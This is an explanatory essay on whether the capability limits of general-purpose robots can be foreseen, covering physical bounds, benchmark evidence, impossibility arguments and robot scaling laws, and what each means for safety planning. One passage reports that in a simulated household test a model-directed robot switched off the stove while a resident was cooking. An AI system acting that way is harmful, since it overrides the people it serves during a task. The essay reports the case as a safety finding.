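# Whether humans can foresee the limits of increasingly capable robots, and what the uncertainty means for safety planning

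## What a robot's limits are, and what it would mean to foresee them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on the physical world with some autonomy. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites a count of about five million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Most of them repeat fixed routines at fixed stations. A newer kind of robot runs on a large neural network and attempts many different tasks in rooms that no engineer has arranged for it. People who write safety rules for robots, or plan for their effects on jobs and care, need some idea of what the machines will and will not be able to do years from now. Experts disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance, and only part of the disagreement comes from using the word "limit" for several different things.

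A capability is a task that a system can complete at a stated success rate under stated conditions. A robot that folds towels in its own laboratory but fails to fold them in a stranger's kitchen therefore has one capability and lacks another.

### Three kinds of limit

Consider a household robot and the instruction to make the bed.

An outer limit is a bound that physical law or mathematics sets for every possible machine. No robot will make a bed in a billionth of a second, since light travels only about thirty centimetres in that time. Pulling a duvet straight also takes force and energy, and the motors that supply them give off heat. These bounds are certain, but they have little bearing on whether a robot can make a bed at all. Human bodies obey the same laws and can make beds, so the laws don't rule out a machine that does the same.

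A system limit is the best performance that a particular design can reach. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls its humanoid robot, in 30 homes around San Francisco that the robot had never entered. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a bed counted as made when the pillows and both corners of the duvet reached the top third of the mattress and the fabric lay smooth, with a minute allowed for each pillow and each side. Partial success earned no credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a human stepped in for safety. Alexander Levi reported in Kommersant that the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56% (Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*). That rate combines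 all three chores, so it does not show how often the robot succeeded at making beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that no independent reviewer has checked the company's result.

The comparison within the test is more informative than the headline success rate. Figure also ran a network with the same architecture and task training, but without the earlier training on recordings of human behaviour, and it succeeded about 9% of the time. Changing one part of the design had moved the system limit a long way. A test result is also only a lower bound on the system limit, since the same design might do better with clearer instructions or more time.

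The limit also depends on what "make a bed" means. A robot could pass Figure's test and fail the one in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a set of public challenges from the roboticist Benjie Holson. Holson requires a top sheet, a bottom sheet, a comforter and decorative pillows, and he treats the fitted sheet and the duvet cover as separate, harder tasks.

A deployment limit is a bound that cost, reliability, law or public acceptance sets on where people use a capable machine. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability would find a large consumer market even at about $20,000. They put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000. A heavy robot in a home must also be safe, and whether a family, an insurer or a regulator accepts it may well depend on its worst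 plausible failure, such as falling on a toddler.

Robots can be deployed for tasks they cannot yet do alone. 1X is taking orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000, and owners will be able to schedule a remote human expert for tasks the software cannot handle, according to Market Business News. The owner can get a bed made even if the robot cannot make one unaided, but this arrangement gives someone outside the home remote access to private rooms, as R&D World's *UniX AI’s new robot can tackle your household chores* notes. A robot's presence in a home is therefore weak evidence about its system limit.

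### Four questions that people run together

Someone who says that robots "will never" or "will soon" make beds may be answering any of four questions.

The question about outer limits is whether any machine at all could do the task. For bed-making the answer is yes, which settles very little about what a particular robot can do. A no would have settled the other questions too, because then no robot could make a bed.

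One question is whether present methods could reach a given capability with more data, larger networks and better motors, or whether somebody must first invent new methods. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson argued that basic laundry folding happens to suit today's techniques, and that useful general-purpose robots will need new ones.

It is hard to predict when robots will do a task, even one within reach of present methods, because the timing depends on money, engineering effort and how many people want the result. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected robots to complete his first set of challenges gradually, with the most difficult taking a year or a year and a half, but that they completed almost the whole set in three months. A few challenges, including hanging a dress shirt, were still unclaimed when he published his second set. His error about timing does not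 refute his claim about methods, since a robot can perform a listed task after heavy training on it and still be far from general-purpose.

People's sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to the order in which robots will gain abilities. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, faster than any person has. Karol Hausman, a founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that picking up a Coke can may turn out to be very hard, and that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive.

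For safety planning, the order in which robots gain abilities can matter more than when they gain them. If household robots become strong and quick before they can reliably notice a child underfoot, they need speed limits and physical barriers. If they can reliably notice the child first, lighter rules might be enough. A planner who predicts the order correctly could therefore prepare the right rules even if they are badly wrong about the year.

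### How a general-purpose robot is built and trained

A current robot may have a humanoid body or a pair of arms on a wheeled base. It uses cameras to see and sensors in its joints to track the position of each limb, and some robots also have touch sensors in their hands. Hands remain a weak point. The human hand has roughly two dozen independent movements and about 17,000 touch receptors, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts. Some robot hands match it on one measure, such as the number of joints, but none matches its combination of strength, sensitivity and durability.

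The controller is increasingly a robot foundation model, a large neural network that is trained on images, text and robot movements and controls a robot across many tasks. A common form is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a plain-language instruction as input and outputs movements. Figure's *Helix* uses a slower network to interpret the scene and the instruction, and a faster one to adjust the motors 200 times a second. A later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a separate network for balance and whole-body movement.

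Training usually has two stages. In the first, pretraining, engineers train the network on a wide range of data so that it learns patterns that hold across many situations. Physical Intelligence says the training mixture for its π0.5 model includes data from other, simpler robots and material on how to break tasks into steps, such as those for making a bed. Figure's pretraining data consists of everyday human activity, which volunteers and paid contributors record with a smartphone app or wearable cameras. Levi reports the company's claim that more than 86,000 people take part each week.

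In the second stage, fine-tuning, engineers train the network further on one task. Much of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person remotely guides the robot through the task many times while the system records camera images and joint movements. The network then learns to produce similar movements in similar scenes. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI.

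A third source of practice is simulation, in which virtual copies of the robot try out movements in software that imitates physics, and training reinforces whatever works. Figure trained its balance network on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in over 200,000 simulations running in parallel. Simulation works well for walking because the robot's surroundings barely respond to it; "the floor doesn't do anything," as the head of one robotics company told Understanding AI. A duvet is harder to simulate because it folds, slides and bunches up.

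The hope is that robots will generalize, meaning that they will succeed in places, with objects or on tasks that were not in their training data. Rivière and Denain regard the failure to generalize as the main bottleneck, though they make a partial exception for laundry and tidying. For instance, *π0.5* (2025) reports success at clearing dishes and laundry in three real homes that were new to the model.

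### Why a video says little about reliability

Most people, including most AI researchers, know these robots only from company videos. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes and making the bed together, one on each side. This shows that the robots' hardware and software can complete the sequence at least once, which refutes anyone who thought they couldn't. The video gives no success rate, so viewers can't tell how often the robots succeed.

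Almost any robot that can occasionally do a task can be filmed doing it well. If a robot succeeds in only one attempt in twenty and a crew films sixty independent attempts, the chance of at least one flawless take is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Second Thoughts adds that companies can arrange the scene to avoid whatever the robot does badly, and can edit out slowness and mistakes. A person may also be controlling the robot. Understanding AI judges it "pretty clear" that people were controlling the Tesla robots that served drinks at an event in 2024.

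Trial-by-trial records look very different from the videos. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a standard test set-up for robot arms, includes the outcome of every attempt. One of its seven models folded a towel in its first two trials and failed in the next three, so anyone who saw only the first two would have thought the problem solved. The same model failed all five trials when the testers moved to conditions unlike those in training.

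A measured success rate is much better evidence than a video clip, but it too applies only to the setting where it was measured. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated test of household assistance, the openly available AI model Gemma directed a robot through 174 combinations of home and task in ten homes. It passed 42%, compared with 60% on the matching tasks in the project's main house. The new homes also revealed a kind of failure that had not appeared in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the situation came up, the robot switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. That finding is probably more useful to a safety planner than either percentage.

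### Uncertainty and the two ways of planning badly

In situations of ordinary risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If Helix 2.5 succeeded at each of the three chores 56% of the time in any new home, and if failures were independent, a buyer could calculate that all three would get done on about 18% of mornings (0.56³). An insurer could do similar calculations for breakages. *HomeLoop* suggests that such calculations quickly become unreliable when the home changes.

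Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or on their probabilities. What robots will do in the 2040s looks like an example. Understanding AI predicts that the remaining obstacles will take many years, perhaps decades, to overcome. Second Thoughts describes a widespread belief in San Francisco that humanoids will soon take over all physical labour, including building more humanoids, and that explosive economic growth will follow. People who hold these two views would disagree about which outcomes are possible as well as how likely each one is.

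Planners still have to act, and they may underestimate or overestimate what robots will be able to do. Underestimating robots leaves people unprepared. A government that assumes robots cannot cope with private homes may have no safety standard ready when families start buying them, and no rules for the remote operators who can see inside. Overestimating them wastes money and forgoes benefits. A care provider might stop training staff because it expects machines that never arrive, or a regulator might keep a modest, useful robot away from disabled people for fear of abilities it does not have. With the same information, guarding harder against one error generally means accepting a greater risk of the other. But the two errors rarely do equal harm, and some mistakes are easier to reverse, so methods for planning under deep uncertainty look for plans that do acceptably in many futures.

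There are broadly four views on how much of this uncertainty better knowledge could remove. Some physicists and theoretical computer scientists think physical law and mathematics fix the limits of every future machine, so people can work them out now. Many forecasters, and many people at the companies that train large models, think measured trends in performance show which abilities are coming and roughly when. Many roboticists expect robots to stay well behind human workers for a long time, even if AI in data centres advances quickly, because physical work is so difficult and data about it so scarce. Some AI safety theorists think nobody can foresee the limits of very capable machines, because working out everything such a machine could do would take abilities equal to its own.

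## The view that physics and mathematics fix the limits

Conservation of energy rules out every machine that runs forever without fuel, including designs that nobody has thought of yet, so an engineer can reject one without seeing the drawings. Trend lines and test results cannot rule out future designs in this way, because they describe only machines that people have already built. The main attraction of looking for the limits of robots in physics and mathematics is that a planner who found one there could write a rule today and never revise it.

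*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the fullest recent list of limits on an artificial superintelligence. It describes such a system as one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The six groups of limits are fundamental physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. The paper gives no numbers for them, but several are easy to calculate.

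### Limits on computing

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Figure's fast neural network adjusts its robot's motors every five milliseconds. In that time, a signal can make a round trip to a point at most 750 kilometres away, or about 500 kilometres through optical fibre, where light travels roughly a third slower. A robot that has to react to a slip within one of those steps therefore needs its controller on board or fairly close by, however good the data centre is.

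Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat that a computer gives off when it erases information. Resetting a bit to zero, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. This lowers the memory's entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

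Suppose an AI chip draws 1,000 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, round figures close to the advertised peak of a recent data-centre chip. Each operation uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation erases only sixteen bits, as when it overwrites an old result, Landauer's minimum is 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the chip uses about eleven million times that minimum. Sixteen is probably too few, because circuits that multiply numbers also discard many intermediate bits. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would still use about 170,000 times the minimum.

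A 1,000-watt chip would drain a household robot's battery quickly. At the thousand-bit minimum, the same computing would use about six milliwatts, less than a small indicator light. Chips will not reach that minimum soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year over the long run. If computing per joule improved as fast, which is only an assumption, chips would take about thirty years to close even the smaller gap. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy than the minimum.

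Two other bounds are even further from current hardware, probably too far to affect any safety plan. Bremermann's limit, which follows from quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy, caps the speed of computation at mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. The chip above handles about 3 × 10¹⁶. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram inside a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, it is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, while a terabyte is 8 × 10¹².

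### Limits on acting and knowing

Everyday tasks come much closer to the limits on physical action. A robot baking bread must wait for the dough to rise. Software can avoid waiting for real events only where a simulation is accurate enough, and Genewein and colleagues give the weather, living organisms and economies as cases where it may not be.

Moving matter takes time and energy too. To carry a cup one metre in a tenth of a second, starting and ending at rest, a robot has to accelerate it at about 400 metres per second squared for half the distance and brake equally hard for the rest. This is about forty times the acceleration of gravity, enough to spill coffee from an open cup, and a better controller could not reduce it.

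A robot's sensors have finite precision, so incomplete knowledge limits what it can do. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every second, a sensor a thousand times more precise extends useful prediction by only about ten seconds.

Computational complexity concerns how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Finding the best way to pack boxes into a van is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A removal firm could load twenty boxes in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. But instead of the best packing, it needs only a good one, which rules of thumb can usually find. Genewein and colleagues concede that complexity results are often worst-case bounds and that approximate methods do far better in practice.

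The limits from logic have a similar gap. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, but an engineer can still prove that a particular robot controller finishes its calculation within five milliseconds.

### A ceiling on intelligence that nobody can compute

Forecasters usually extrapolate from existing systems. Genewein and colleagues also try to set an upper bound on machine intelligence, using an idealised agent called AIXI that their co-author Marcus Hutter devised.

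AIXI receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment and chooses actions. It begins with every computable hypothesis about how the environment behaves and what produces reward. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its weight, so one that needs twenty bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of one that needs ten. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each new observation and reward. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight. It explores when the information is likely to bring more reward than exploring gives up.

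Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there. The sum runs over all computable environments. No agent can score higher than AIXI, although a specialised program may well beat it on a particular benchmark.

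No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it from below, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing computing power for small gains. AIXI also cannot treat itself as part of the world it reasons about, because it considers only computable worlds and is not computable. Researchers have proposed an extension that deals with this, but the omission in the original form is serious for a robot, because a robot's computer is part of its world and can overheat or get wet.

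A more basic difficulty for robots is that the theory takes the set of available actions as given. AIXI attached to a two-fingered gripper would choose the gripper's movements as well as anything could, but it would still be limited to what two fingers can do. The ceiling applies to choosing actions, so it leaves open what a better body might do. Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts of general robotics out of their report.

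### Experiments that intelligence cannot skip

The time that physical processes take may limit future machines more than any bound on computing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligent system could propose hypotheses very quickly but would still need experiments to find out which were true. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Archimedes, however brilliant, could not have worked out relativity without the observations and mathematics that came later. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar "embodied bottleneck" and add that it would slow any effort by AI systems to improve their own hardware.

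Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, tested the consequences in a simulation. An agent faces 100 real hypotheses and 900 duds. It already knows a tenth of the real ones, and it can test some of the others only after confirming their prerequisites. Luuk represents intelligence as β, the probability that the agent picks the most valuable available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses is productive, the chance that the agent picks a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 0.9 is therefore at most nine times as likely to pick a productive hypothesis as one with β = 0.1, however small r is.

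Luuk set a digital test to take 1 unit of time and a physical test to take 100. Over 100 runs in the physical setting, the agent with β = 0.1 needed 8,753 units on average to make every gain it could, and the agent with β = 0.9 needed 979. A perfect chooser needed 902 units in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital setting.

These results depend heavily on the values Luuk chose. The 902 units are roughly nine successful tests in a row at 100 units each, so most of the contrast between physical and digital work comes from the units Luuk assigned to each. The simulation does not show that real experiments have a fixed duration, and Luuk acknowledges that it leaves out better instruments, which could make later tests much faster. The ninefold ceiling also depends on setting the ordinary agent at 0.1. Against an agent that chooses almost at random, the ceiling is a thousandfold.

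The underlying argument is still sound where tests are slow and each depends on the last. Nine successive tests take a minute and a half if each is a ten-second attempt to grasp a sock, and eighteen years if each is a two-year trial of how a hip joint wears. Running tests in parallel gets more of them done, as Luuk notes, but does not shorten a two-year trial. So the argument gives little reason to expect robots to learn folding slowly, since the attempts are short and a company can run many robots at once. It is stronger for new battery materials, or for finding out how people with dementia fare after a year with a care robot. It is weak where engineers only need to combine knowledge they already have.

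### The claim that minds cannot be modelled

None of these limits rules out a machine as able as a person. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the much stronger claim that nobody will ever build a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a human. According to the PhilPeople abstract of the second edition, the core argument is unchanged.

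Landgrebe and Smith argue that to match human intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and in their view nobody can build such a model of any complex system, including the brain. They compare this conclusion to the impossibility of perpetual motion because they think the barrier is mathematical, not just a limit of today's technology.

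"Complex" has a strict meaning here. Simon (2023), reviewing the book in *Dialectica*, lists seven features of a complex system. Its parts and boundaries change over time, different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Averages over its possible states do not predict its path, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its relation to its surroundings keeps changing, and it is chaotic. The weather fits this description, and arguably so does a kitchen with small children.

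In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith grants that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules, but denies that this means it can discover the rules of every activity in an open environment. Part of this worry is familiar to roboticists as the problem of generalization, but Smith presents it as impossible to solve.

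That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of mathematical model fail. Unlike conservation of energy, which applies even to machines that nobody has designed, a survey of existing techniques does not cover mathematics that nobody has invented. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the missing mathematics would have to be an even bigger advance than calculus. They may be right, but this is a judgement about difficulty and does not prove that such mathematics is impossible.

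Simon questions whether engineers need such a model. Programs can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will make landfall. Copying one person's brain might require that kind of exact prediction, but building something with human-level intelligence requires only making another example of the type. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, adds that people can build systems whose behaviour they cannot model mathematically, such as a program that rewrites itself as it runs.

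Robots already provide some evidence for these replies. By Figure's count, its robot completed more than half of its chores in unfamiliar homes, and it did so without emulating a human brain. Tidying a room takes far less than general intelligence, so this doesn't refute the conclusion about minds. But it shows that even if the conclusion is true, we can infer little from it about which household tasks robots will learn.

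In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith contend that models can never fully capture the climate or the brain. People don't fully capture them either, yet they get through storms with rough and often mistaken models. Simon argues that if this counts as coping, rough models may be good enough for machines too.

The view does support a more modest claim, that nobody can prove in advance that a robot will be safe in every household. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar argument about self-driving cars, which they think need a reliability that only mathematical proof provides and that no one can achieve where complex systems are involved. Rapaport replies that the cars need only have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, though he allows that they might have new kinds. A household robot's good overall record could likewise hide a new kind of failure, as when the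 simulated robot in *HomeLoop* switched off the stove while someone was cooking.

### Why the bounds rarely settle a particular task

Genewein and colleagues state the main objection to this approach in the caption to their table of limits. It is hard to work out from those limits whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The same is true of most robot tasks.

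Suppose a care robot carries an 80-kilogram patient up one floor. Lifting that weight three metres takes about 2,400 joules, or two-thirds of a watt-hour. A laptop battery holds enough energy for this, even after adding the robot's own weight and very inefficient motors. Whether the robot can do the job depends on grip, balance, the patient's skin and what happens if the patient panics. The table of limits doesn't help with any of these.

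The bounds can rule out an action when the task fixes a distance and a time. If an operator on Earth controls a robot on the Moon and the robot drops a tool from a height of one metre, the tool lands after about 1.1 seconds. The camera image takes about 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, so the tool is on the ground before the operator sees it slip. No advance in AI will let the operator order a catch in time. A controller on the robot would avoid this delay, so the limit applies to control from Earth and doesn't show what lunar robots in general can do.

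The physics most useful for safety is more ordinary. Suppose a child steps out 30 centimetres in front of a household robot. A robot that stops by gripping a level floor cannot slow down faster than friction allows. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, it cannot stop in time from more than about 1.7 metres a second, a brisk walk. If it needs a tenth of a second to notice the child and start braking, the maximum speed falls to about 1.3 metres a second. A regulator could set a speed limit on that basis now, without forecasting how clever robots will become.

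## The view that measured trends show the limits

A regulator can use friction to calculate a safe speed for a household robot, but not to predict whether the robot will be able to fold a shirt in 2029. Many forecasters use trends to predict abilities like that. They measure how performance has changed as engineers added data, computing power or years of work, fit a curve to the measurements, and extend the curve to predict later performance.

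This view is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand how a neural network works. Harbour masters used tide tables centuries before anyone could explain the tides, and a good trend curve can be useful in the same way. *RoboJEPA*, a study of robot models from Meta (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), points out that developers with such a curve can estimate how much ten times as much computing will improve performance before paying for it.

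Forecasting what robots will be able to do by a given date requires combining several curves. The first tracks the computing power available over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together with improvements in hardware, this increases effective computing roughly tenfold a year. A second curve relates computing or data to the errors a network makes, and a third relates those errors to success at tasks. Genewein and colleagues treat predicting how computing translates into abilities as harder than predicting the growth of computing.

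### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links performance to the amount of data, computing power or model size. The commonest form is a power law:

Y = β · X^α

Here X might be the number of kitchens in which a robot has trained, and Y how far it falls short of a perfect score in a new kitchen. If more training helps, α is negative. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log Y = α log X + log β, so the measurements fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

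Suppose α is −0.5 and a robot trained in 8 kitchens falls 40% short of a perfect score. With 32 kitchens it will fall 20% short, with 128 kitchens 10%, and with 512 kitchens 5%. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many kitchens. A company that had paid for the first 128 could estimate the cost of the next improvement, if the trend continued.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that when robots learn by copying demonstrations, their performance with new objects and in new places improves roughly as a power law in the number of training objects and environments. Adding demonstrations without adding objects or environments brought no such regular gain. If this holds more widely, a company would gain more from an hour of towel-folding demonstrations in each of a hundred homes than from a hundred hours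 in one laboratory.

Lin and colleagues' formula includes no minimum error, so if it held indefinitely, enough variety would bring a robot arbitrarily close to a perfect score. They recognised that some error would probably remain however much data they added, but with only six data points they could not justify fitting a third parameter for it, even though that parameter matters most for knowing a robot's limits.

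### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

RoboJEPA does have a fitted floor. It is a family of world models, which are networks that predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given action. RoboJEPA predicts a compressed description of the images instead of the pixels. To direct a robot, an operator supplies a photograph of the finished task, and a planning program searches for the movements whose predicted result is closest to the photograph.

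Zholus and colleagues trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They fitted four candidate formulas to the models with up to 2 billion parameters, then checked how well each one predicted the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. The ordinary power law with a floor is

L(C) = E + A · C^α

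where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, L is the average error when the model predicts nine steps ahead, and E is the floor. The second-order power law lets the exponent itself change as computing grows, so that the line on the logarithmic plot can bend:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

The other two candidates are more flexible formulas from earlier work on scaling. The second-order law extrapolated best, both on recordings from a real robot and in simulated kitchens.

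| Formula | Extrapolation error, real robot (thousandths) | Extrapolation error, simulated kitchens (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power law | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken neural scaling law | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified neural scaling law | 1.4 | 5.7 |

This is better evidence than a close fit to existing results, because Zholus and colleagues fitted the curves without the larger models. But they then chose the formula that did best on the two largest sizes, so only a still larger model could test it independently.

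Formulas that give similar results within the measured range can predict very different limits. In the simulated kitchens, the two power laws give almost identical errors at 10²² operations, about 0.201 and 0.203. But the ordinary law has an error floor of 0.075 and the second-order law a floor of 0.171, so two forecasters who agree about every existing model could still disagree about the limit by more than a factor of two.

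According to the second-order law, the models were already close to their floor. Zholus and colleagues then changed the last phase of training, having the models practise predicting ten steps ahead instead of two and using some sharper images. The fitted floor fell, which showed that the earlier floor was a property of one training recipe. A planner who had taken it for the limit of world models in general would have been wrong.

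### The rising price of precision

Household robots mostly need to cope with variety, whereas a robot that assembles electronics handles the same few parts all day but has to place them exactly. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations a robot arm needs as the required precision increases. They looked into this after standard methods did unexpectedly badly on precise tasks but dramatically better when the tasks were made slightly less strict.

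All the experiments were simulated. The arm had to push a square peg into a square hole, stack two slender blocks, or roll a ball through a target. In the peg task, the precision P was the clearance between peg and hole, which Xu and colleagues varied from 10 millimetres down to 4. They kept the learning method fixed and trained more than 100 networks on different numbers of demonstrations, typically a few hundred to a few thousand.

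The failure rate at any one clearance fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended heavily on the clearance. Doubling the demonstrations cut failures by about 39% at 10 millimetres, but only by about 12% at 4 millimetres.

Xu and colleagues then worked out how many demonstrations, N, the arm would need to reach a chosen success rate at each clearance. The results fitted

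log N = m/(P − c) + n

where m and n are fitted numbers and c is what they call the limit precision. As P gets close to c, the denominator approaches zero and the required number of demonstrations shoots up. At c itself, no number is enough.

For the peg task at 50% success, m is 8.59, n is 7.62 and c is 2.35 millimetres. At 90% success, m is 28.62, n is 7.42 and c is the same. These numbers agree with the separately fitted failure rates only if the logarithm is to base 2. With that base, the formula gives the following requirements.

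| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |
| 3 mm (outside the tested range) | 1.9 million | 3 quadrillion |

Going from 5 to 4 millimetres multiplies the work needed for 50% success by about four, and going from 4 to 3 multiplies it by about 260. If the formula is right, a company that has just managed 4 millimetres and plans for another fourfold increase will fall far short of the work needed to reach 3.

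The exact figures in the lower rows of the 90% column deserve little trust. Xu and colleagues got figures such as 29 million demonstrations by extending the power law for failures far beyond their data, and then fitted the precision law to the results. The fits explain more than 96% of the variation in every case, but the peg task has only five clearances and the formula has three adjustable numbers, so a close fit there is weak evidence. Each combination of clearance and data size also rests on a single training run, scored by the average of its three best results during training, which makes every network look somewhat better than it typically was. The steep rise is probably real, since it appeared in all three tasks, but its exact position is much less certain, and nobody has yet checked it on a physical robot.

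### What moves the limit

Xu and colleagues repeated the peg experiment, changing one part of the set-up at a time. Removing the camera from the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. According to the formula, a clearance of 3 millimetres had been possible with very large resources, but without the camera it became impossible with any amount.

Changing the demonstrations had the opposite effect. In the original set-up, a scripted expert approached the hole cautiously and made two small corrections at the entrance. It succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres, but because it hesitated, nearly identical camera images could come before different movements, which made the demonstrations harder for the network to learn from. A second expert pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. Xu and colleagues trained the network on only this expert's successful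 attempts. The network became more precise, and the limit fell to 1.27 millimetres.

Making the task less varied, by changing only the objects' positions between attempts and keeping their sizes and orientations the same, lowered c to 1.00 millimetre. This is partly just an easier problem, so the result is weaker evidence of how a company might improve a robot, but it shows that the limit depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine.

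The trend also depended on the network's size. In the ball-rolling task, success was almost unrelated to the amount of data when the network was a standard size. After Xu and colleagues enlarged it, the power law fitted almost perfectly. Someone who had tested only the smaller network could easily have concluded that more data would never help.

The precision law therefore predicts the limit of one particular system, not of robots in general. Engineers have long achieved high precision without demonstrations, by programming a robot from a mathematical model of its movements and the forces on it. Even for a single product, the predicted limit holds only until the manufacturer changes something that affects it. A software update based on new demonstrations could reach every robot already in use without visibly changing the machine. A safety case that relies on a robot being too clumsy to do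 something therefore needs a new measurement of the robot's precision after each update.

The law is still useful within one design. Xu and colleagues suggest that engineers could fit it from relatively few experiments at easier tolerances, then estimate whether a stricter tolerance is worth attempting. If performance worsens as predicted when the tolerance tightens, the system is probably near its limit, but if performance changes erratically, there is probably a programming mistake.

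### Whether abilities arrive without warning

Smooth error curves would be of little use to a safety planner if dangerous or useful abilities still appeared suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger language models had but smaller ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap.

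Suppose a robot must get ten steps right to make a bed, and its chance of success is the same at each. At 80% per step, it makes the bed 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who counted only finished beds, as Figure did in its test homes, would see the robot go from nearly useless to fairly good, even though its success at each step improved gradually.

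This makes the jump easier to explain, but the robot's owner still experiences a jump. If the harm happens only when all the steps succeed, the ability's gradual growth often matters for safety only if somebody measured the steps early enough to give a warning.

RoboJEPA tested the same question more recently, with robots. As training compute grew, abilities appeared in a sensible order. Models could move the arm to a chosen position from around 10²⁰ operations, and do so while holding an object from about 3 × 10²⁰. Their ability to reach around an obstacle improved sharply near 10²¹. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²², although prediction error had fallen smoothly throughout.

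If a developer's training runs quadrupled in size every year, as Genewein and colleagues say the largest ones have over the past decade, its models would take a little over three years to progress from moving the arm to pushing objects. A forecaster who had only the smaller models' scores at pushing could not have predicted this, because those scores were all zero. The forecaster would have had to extend the curve for prediction error instead, and to know how low the error must be before pushing works, which nobody knows until some model succeeds.

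Error also does not always predict success. When the models had practised predicting only two steps ahead, their results at reaching around the obstacle were erratic, and a 300-million-parameter model did better than one with a billion. A clear trend appeared only after the longer practice. Zholus and colleagues recommend that developers first build a test for the ability they care about, then estimate how much computing that ability needs.

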